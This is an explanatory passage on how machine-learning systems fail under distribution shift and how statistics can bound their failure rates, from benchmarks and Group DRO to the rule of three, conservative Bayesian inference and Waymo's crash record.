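The same team found the effect in a medical system, though with less data. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed of their final training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a skin-condition classifier. Its copies varied suspiciously in only one of the four skin types examined, and the team called that analysis exploratory.

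Seeds also matter when comparing methods, because if two runs of one method can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two methods may be weak evidence that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual statistics for medical imaging and shows by simulation that more evidence is then needed to claim that one model beats another.

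### Benchmarks of corrupted and shifted data

The distorted images in these tests came from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs at five severities each. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and compression. Some are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

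$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

In 2019, ResNet-50's error averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's across the 15 corruptions, or about 23% lower. On clean images, its error was 45% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general without becoming much less sensitive to corruption.

Those figures are now out of date, partly because models now learn from billions of web images, where blur and compression are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may only reflect training on similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that they expected to be rare even on the web. One replaces the image with a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

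One large web-trained model sorted undistorted photographs into 16 broad classes with 99.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% on the checkerboard images, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers. After further training on other photographs with the same six distortions, it reached 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distortions had not destroyed the information needed to classify most of these images.

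Li and colleagues also tested 58 models against 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best model matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people still did better on the strongest version of one that cuts the image into bent vertical strips. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. The comparison slightly overstates how well the models do, because it uses the best of the 58 for each condition, while a developer has to choose one model for all of them.

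Models that answer questions about images show similar unevenness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them with 133 distortion settings, which varied in kind and strength. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% with clean images. Most mild distortions lowered their scores by a percentage point or less. Only 5 to 13 of the 133 settings, depending on the model, cut accuracy by more than a tenth.

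Those few settings were hard to guess by eye. A severe loss of brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their highest strength. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the image. The worst-affected model could answer 40% of the questions without an image, so a loss of that size removed about 70% of the benefit of having one. Larger models were not clearly more robust. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, had a worst loss of 29 points, against 26 for a model from the same family with 4 billion. All 11 models were open-weight and small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems.

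Artificial distortions are easy to control, but success on them may not carry over to changes that happen in use. *WILDS* (2020) collected ten data sets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another hospital, where the staining differs. In another, a model learns to identify 182 animal species from one set of automatic cameras and is tested on images from cameras in new places. In a third, a model classifies land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards.

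A wheat detector trained on European fields may do worse in North America because the fields are unfamiliar, or because the wheat there grows more densely and is harder for any model to count. Where there was enough data, WILDS separated these explanations by training a second model on a mix of old and new conditions and testing both models on the new ones. The second model did well, so the new images were not simply harder. On every data set, the standard model scored substantially lower under the new conditions.

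That last result partly reflects how the data sets were chosen, as WILDS acknowledges. WILDS includes data sets in which performance dropped and leaves out others, from fields such as medicine and education, in which a real shift did little harm. It therefore shows that ordinary changes of place and time can badly degrade a model, but it gives no estimate of how often they do.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

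For many shifts, it does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and measured each one on familiar and on shifted data. If $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are a model's two accuracies, the results often lay close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the shift. For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, tested on a second collection built by the same procedure, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation, and for the satellite images it accounted for 98.4%. Models on the line still lost accuracy under the shift, but those that were more accurate on familiar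 data were nearly always more accurate on shifted data too.

The tumour images from WILDS were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. The line also fitted less closely for some types of artificial noise, and it accounted for only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch on animal-camera images.

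This fits with the seed experiments. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, so differences in general ability dominated the results. D'Amour and colleagues held ability fixed, which left only the scatter around the line. A developer can usually rely on the ordinary test score to choose between a poor model and a good one, but it may be no help in choosing among several finalists with nearly equal scores.

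Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed this in experiments on coloured digits and satellite images, when many training labels were wrong and a misleading feature agreed with the right answer more often in training than in use. When few labels were wrong, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together, as it usually does. The satellite models also kept this usual relation if training stopped before they had memorised the wrong labels.

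To fit the line, at least some models must be tested on inputs from the new conditions whose correct answers are known. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without known answers, for instance by measuring how confident a model is on the new inputs or how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the shift changes the mix of groups in the data and a misleading feature is strongly tied to the answer. When the groups were categories of object, without such a feature, five of the methods had average rank correlations with true accuracy between 0.64 and 0.79.

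### Training for the worst cases

Since training by average error neglects rare groups, an obvious remedy is to train on something other than the average. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. In the version called Group DRO, developers divide the training data into known groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so training minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst.

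Conditional value at risk needs no groups. It is the mean of the worst fraction $\tau$ of losses. For $N$ losses in descending order, $L_1 \ge L_2 \ge \dots \ge L_N$, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the usual estimate as the average of the $m$ largest, where $m$ is $\tau N$ rounded up to a whole number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau \approx \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_m}{m}.$$

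Suppose three models each classify ten images, eight plain and two camouflaged, as "tank" or "truck". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| Model | Losses, plain | Losses, camouflaged | Average | Worst group | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight of 0.1 | 2.0 and 1.0 | **0.38** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | seven of 0.4, one of 1.6 | two of 0.6 | 0.56 | **0.6** | 1.1 |
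| C | eight of 0.7 | two of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | **0.7** |

A different model does best on each criterion. Model B does best on the worst group despite one bad error on a plain image, because averaging over the other plain images reduces its effect. Model C does best on the worst 20%, but its loss of 0.7 means it always gives the right answer a probability of about 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Löhr and colleagues give a less extreme example of how focusing on the largest losses favours hedging: when the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, and only losses above 0.5 count, the best forecast is about 61% and 39%.

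Conditional value at risk also bounds the harm from some shifts. It equals the highest expected loss under any distribution in which no input is more than $1/\tau$ times as common as in training. If the rule for correct answers stays the same and no input becomes more than ten times as common, the expected loss in use cannot exceed the mean of the worst 10% of losses in training. The bound does not cover inputs that were impossible in training. Conditional value at risk is also hard to estimate because it depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest data, where Löhr and colleagues warn that estimates tend to go wrong. They instead guard against every distribution that the nearby training data make plausible.

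In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested Group DRO on three data sets. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to say how two sentences relate, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

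| Data set and training | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, full training | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, full training | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
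| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, which brings the worst group's training loss as close to zero as the average loss. Neither objective then favours a model that will recognise new waterbirds on land. Stopping training early, or strongly penalising large parameters, prevents the perfect fit, so training must trade one group's loss against another's.

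The early-stopped rows exaggerate the benefit, because stopping early harms ordinary training on two of the data sets. Compared with the better of the two ordinary models, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by one to four points. These are still large improvements, but the method requires someone to know the groups in advance and label them.

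Later work tries to remove that requirement. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a fully trained network handles most examples by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to each training image, finds the images for which the network's answer changes, and gives them more weight in a new round of training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels.

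Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several corrections on data sets where most of the rare groups had only two examples. Scores on the data used to choose between models greatly overestimated the final test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A model that guesses between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search over many settings will usually find one that does so by chance.

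### New domains and the strength of the ordinary method

Group DRO improves results for groups that were present in training, even if they were rare. Doing well in a domain that was absent from training is harder. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for this, most of which look for features that stay the same across several training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with empirical risk minimisation on seven image data sets. They trained on all domains but one (photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example) and tested on the one left out. The comparison, which required training 45,900 networks, gave every method the same network architecture, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts.

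Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best alternative averaged 67.2%, and Group DRO averaged 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules used to choose the settings. With a larger network and careful tuning, ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard data sets. Much of the field's apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a weak baseline.

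A data set of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next, is an informative exception to the averages. A method designed for that kind of change scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test domain. When they used only training data, both scored about 52%. The method could therefore produce a good model, but the researchers could not identify it from the training domains alone.

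*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take both images and text on examples in which some feature points to the wrong answer. The more kinds of misleading feature the training included, the better both models did on kinds that were not in the training data. But both became less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because they had learned to rely less on features that are usually helpful.

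### Training a model so that its worst failures can be forecast

All these methods try to make bad cases rarer or milder. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, pursue a different aim, which is to make the severity of the worst cases foreseeable from a small test. They build on a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each test input receives a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing, so the method can work even if the test contains no failures. If $S(s)$ is the fraction of inputs with a score above $s$, the method assumes that for high scores

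$$\log S(s) \approx a s + b,$$

fits $a$ and $b$ to the highest test scores, and extends the line. If one input in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, the forecast is that one in a million will score above 12.

The forecast is too low if a rare and dangerous kind of input appears in use but, by chance, not in the test. It can also fail on natural data. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that each of eleven language models would begin its reply to a toxic user message with an offensive word. For all eleven, the forecast underestimated the highest such probability among the messages held back to represent use.

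Better forecasting cannot help much if scores on common inputs carry no information about scores on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part and forecast the highest deployment scores from the test part. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's squared error. Their main version blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score.

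The method was tested on a language model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training directly against leaks. In a simulated maze with rare layouts full of traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the 15 from training the agent only to do well. Fitting a simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised the two maze factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

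The password result has limited practical use because both kinds of training had already cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and few people would need an accurate forecast at that level. A more relevant test used a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the toxic messages, and it improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the new inputs were always of kinds included in training.

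### From benchmark scores to conditions of use

The seed experiments refute the general claim that models with equal test scores are interchangeable, since one good counterexample is enough. Controlled comparisons can also rank methods, as long as the shift is specified. For example, Group DRO with labelled groups and early stopping beats ordinary training on rare groups like those in Waterbirds.

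Estimating a failure probability also requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy weighted by the real frequencies of the corruptions, but their benchmark gives all 15 kinds equal weight because nobody has frequencies that would suit every camera and place. Overall accuracy can depend heavily on these frequencies. The ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues would be about 61% accurate if every image had altered brightness, but only about 10% accurate if every image had motion blur.

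Developers have no score to weight for conditions that no benchmark includes, and results on similar conditions are a poor substitute. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur failed to protect networks against other types, and the models that Saxena and colleagues tested coped with severe darkness but not with mild frosting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that every method for new domains assumes that something stays constant between the training domains and the new one, and they call these assumptions untestable. They are untestable in advance, but developers can check them in a new domain once they have labelled examples from it. By then, the system may already be in use.

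## Counting failures in tests and in service

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run the finished system under the conditions of use and count its failures. This can be done without knowing how the model learned or which features it relies on. However, it takes a great many trials, because a system safe enough for critical work fails so rarely that most tests of practical size will record no failures.

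### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability $p$ of failing on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty trials without a failure give a limit of about 10%, which matters for weapons because they often undergo few tests. Testing can verify modest targets. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites one failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for deploying robots that handle objects. Showing that a robot meets this threshold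 takes about 30,000 items without a failure.

The 95% means that a system with a failure probability above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This does not imply a 95% probability that the failure probability is below the limit, because that also depends on how plausible a low value was before the test.

One failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many. A system must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that just meets the limit will pass 5% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often will pass 74% of the time.

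### One failure in a billion hours

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still take a century.

Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

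Debugging does not make the method practical. Programmers usually fix each fault as it appears, and a reliability growth model extrapolates the trend in failures to predict how reliable the program has become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, a program handling ten inputs a second would meet their target after 23 fixes. But the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

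Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

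Counting failures works better for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight-control software and vehicle cameras handle many inputs a second, so they do not get this reduction.

Another approach is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If the programs failed independently, modest evidence about each would support a strong claim about the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which such programs failed together far more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A tester could measure how often they fail together only by observing the combined system, which again takes too long.

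Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple forecast. Suppose that a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, and that every failure rate $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure, and a 90% chance of running another 111. For a 50% chance of a billion more, it would first have to run a billion hours without failure. They conclude that anyone who is confident of extreme reliability after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

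A system may be far more reliable than its tests can prove. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only from the service records of very many switches. The one-in-a-billion target is not extravagant, because even at that failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%.

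Readers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computing has made much larger tests possible, but other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If there is a 1% chance that the marking program will miss a whole type of failure, a billion clean trials cannot rule out that type.

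### How many miles for road deaths

Cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers provide a benchmark. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence.

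| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three: $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would hold only if there were no deaths. The second row is much larger because measuring a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The third allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, partly because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, though it had fallen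 from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

Developers have far more data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept extrapolations of the disengagement trend for planning but not for safety decisions. Takeovers may fall because the software has improved, or because the people supervising it have come to trust it more.

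### Conservative Bayesian inference

A manufacturer seldom starts a road test knowing nothing about the car. Bayesian statistics can combine earlier knowledge with the test record, but the ordinary version needs a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Few people could justify one, and a record with few or no failures does little to correct a bad choice. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers first developed for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, asks for much less. It works as follows:

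1. The assessor states a limited belief: with probability $\theta$, the failure probability per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. This goal is stricter than the bound $p$ that the assessor wants to establish.
2. Infinitely many probability distributions fit this belief. The method considers all of them.
3. Bayes' theorem updates each distribution with the test record.
4. The assessor reports the lowest probability that any of the updated distributions gives to the claim that the failure probability is at most $p$.

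Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst distribution puts all its weight on two values. For a clean record of $n$ miles, it is easy to see which ones. The favourable weight $\theta$ sits at $\epsilon$, the worst value that still meets the goal. The remaining $1-\theta$ sits just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The confidence in the claim is then

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

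Take $p$ as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and $\epsilon$ as a rate 100 times lower, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a possible goal. The formula gives these distances for 95% confidence:

| Belief, before the test, that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior belief cuts the test to a quarter of the RAND figure, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that relatively high prior confidence could make road testing feasible. But in the last row, the assessor was already 95% sure before testing, so the claim didn't need the test. And for a claim of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor who was 90% sure the system met a goal 100 times stricter would still need 755 million hours of testing without a failure.

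A failure can also make the method stricter than the classical one. The assessor must then add a lower bound on the failure probability, set by events that no software could prevent, such as a tyre bursting on a highway. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, $10^{-15}$ per mile. After one death, the favourable weight in the worst distribution moves down to that bound, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever have had the crash. With a 90% prior belief, the car would need about 1.56 billion miles with no further deaths, compared with 435 million by the classical method.

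The source of $\theta$ therefore matters a great deal. It cannot be the same miles, because that would count them twice. Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These can be simple enough for conventional verification. An assessor can then estimate what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, proved free of dangerous faults over long service, and set $\theta$ slightly lower to be cautious.

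Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed on its next project. If the method has succeeded on all $n$ past projects, and nothing else is known about it, that chance is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which would reduce the road test to about 51 million miles, but few developers have made ten comparable products. A high score on a held-out test set is a poor substitute for such a record, because a model can score well and still fail in every rare condition. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of suitable prior beliefs for driverless cars as an open problem.

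The method can also govern a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits early use so that the chance of a failure in the next period stays low, and expands use as failure-free miles accumulate. Early users still bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well. The approach needs a forecast of failure-free operation over a limited period, which is easier to support than a claim about the lifetime failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case forecasts of this kind.

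### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far rest on independent trials, constant conditions and an unchanging system. Learned systems in service often violate all three.

Suppose a car records a million camera frames over 100 drives, and its detector makes no errors. If the frames were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be three per million frames. But if the light and weather on each drive determine whether the detector works at all, there were only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is failure on 3% of drives.

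*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. Oddly, in its driverless-car example, a few failures can let confidence in the car approach 100%, given enough further driving. This is probably because a failure followed by successes shows that outcomes can change from mile to mile, while a clean record could mean that every mile repeated one easy test. Failures in a row require more driving than scattered ones.

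Constant conditions matter because a record without failures, like a low average error, puts only a loose upper limit on the failure rate in a rare condition. If one in 1,000 of the 275 million miles has snow, the limit for snow is about 1,100 deaths per 100 million miles, a thousand times the overall limit. If a company moves its fleet from a dry city to a snowy one, only the weaker limit applies to its driving in snow.

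The number of attempts that a test record can cover also depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous four-stage task. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it never succeeds. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is below 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any stage in real use than it did in the tests, which the tests do not check.

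Updates are harder still to assess, because a new version is strictly a new system with no operating record. Engineers can often argue that a small change to an ordinary program affects only one part of it, but retraining a network can change every parameter. Even changing only the random seed can change many answers, as D'Amour and colleagues found with copies of ResNet-50. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound, so even a repaired system needs a long run without failures before people can trust it.

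Miles driven with the old version still count as evidence if there is reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. An assessor who is 95% confident in the old version, and 99% confident that the new one is no worse, can be at least 94% confident in the new one. After ten such updates without further evidence, this lower bound falls to 85%. The 99% confidence needs its own evidence, which a higher average score for the retrained model does not provide. Zhao and colleagues treat the problem more fully with a joint belief about the failure rates before and after the change, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites later work that extends this.

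### Weighting tests by conditions of use

Random driving samples each condition about as often as it occurs, so most of the miles are uneventful. Developers therefore prefer scenario tests, which set up difficult situations on purpose. Like benchmark scores, the results need weighting by frequency to give a failure probability. If situations of type $i$ make up a fraction $w_i$ of use, and the system fails in a fraction $p_i$ of them, the overall failure probability is

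$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

An operational design domain lists the permitted conditions but usually not how often each occurs. Software engineers call a list that includes these frequencies an operational profile. Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that a developer without an operational profile can test every type of scenario on a list and still not know the remaining risk.

Scenario tests are not always better than random driving at finding faults, either. Suppose 10,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 types of scenario, and a fault affects only one type. If that type makes up one in 10,000 situations in use, and the fault shows in a tenth of the situations of that type, random driving through 10,000 situations has a 90% chance of missing it. The scenario tests include 100 situations of that type and will almost certainly find it. If the affected type instead makes up half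 of use, and the fault shows in one in 1,000 situations of that type, random driving misses it less than 1% of the time, while the scenario tests miss it 90% of the time. This second fault is also 50 times as likely to appear in use, so missing it does more harm.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows with a toy example how far the weights can move a result. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there should be

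$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7}\times 95\% = 90.7\%.$$

Either tester could have reached this figure by reweighting the results, but reweighting reduces precision. The first tester has only 100 dogs, which now carry 43% of the weight, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 340 randomly chosen images.

A real domain has far more than two classes. Wiesbrock's main example is a self-driving train, where the classes combine weather, track curvature, signals, crossings and people. There are too many combinations to list a probability for each, so engineers specify how common each feature is by itself and use simple functions to describe the main dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then computes a full distribution that fits these specifications. Testers can draw representative cases from it or use it to reweight old results. They should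 keep dividing a class until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within it, though Wiesbrock admits that engineers can seldom meet this condition in full.

The number of tests needed remains a problem. Suppose a train may fail to detect at most one in a million people on the track, and it actually fails to detect one in two million. To limit the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing such a system to 5% each, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 32 million test cases, each with a person on the track. He suggests generating them by simulation.

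In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in ten billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Testers who want to show that the detector meets the limit for each group need a full-sized test for each.

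The weights are estimates, least certain for rare conditions. Classes with no tests are a bigger problem, because the system could fail in every situation they cover. If they make up one in 10,000 situations in use, the overall failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000, however many tests the system passes elsewhere. To support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion by counting alone, testers would have to know that the situations they didn't test, including those they never thought of, together make up less than one in a billion.

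### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven farther in service than any developer could practically drive in testing. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026).

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. Its published method takes the human rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo raises that rate to allow for unreported crashes, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting is the one Wiesbrock recommends, applied to the human crash rate.

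At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries in 270 million miles, so chance cannot explain a difference of this size. The serious doubts concern whether the comparison is fair, especially since Waymo made it. For example, the result depends partly on the correction for unreported crashes. If the true human rate were 25% lower than Waymo assumes, the reduction would be 76% instead of 82%. The advantage would disappear only if Waymo had overstated the human rate by a factor of more than five. That is hard to believe, so the record is strong evidence that the fleet had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar trips.

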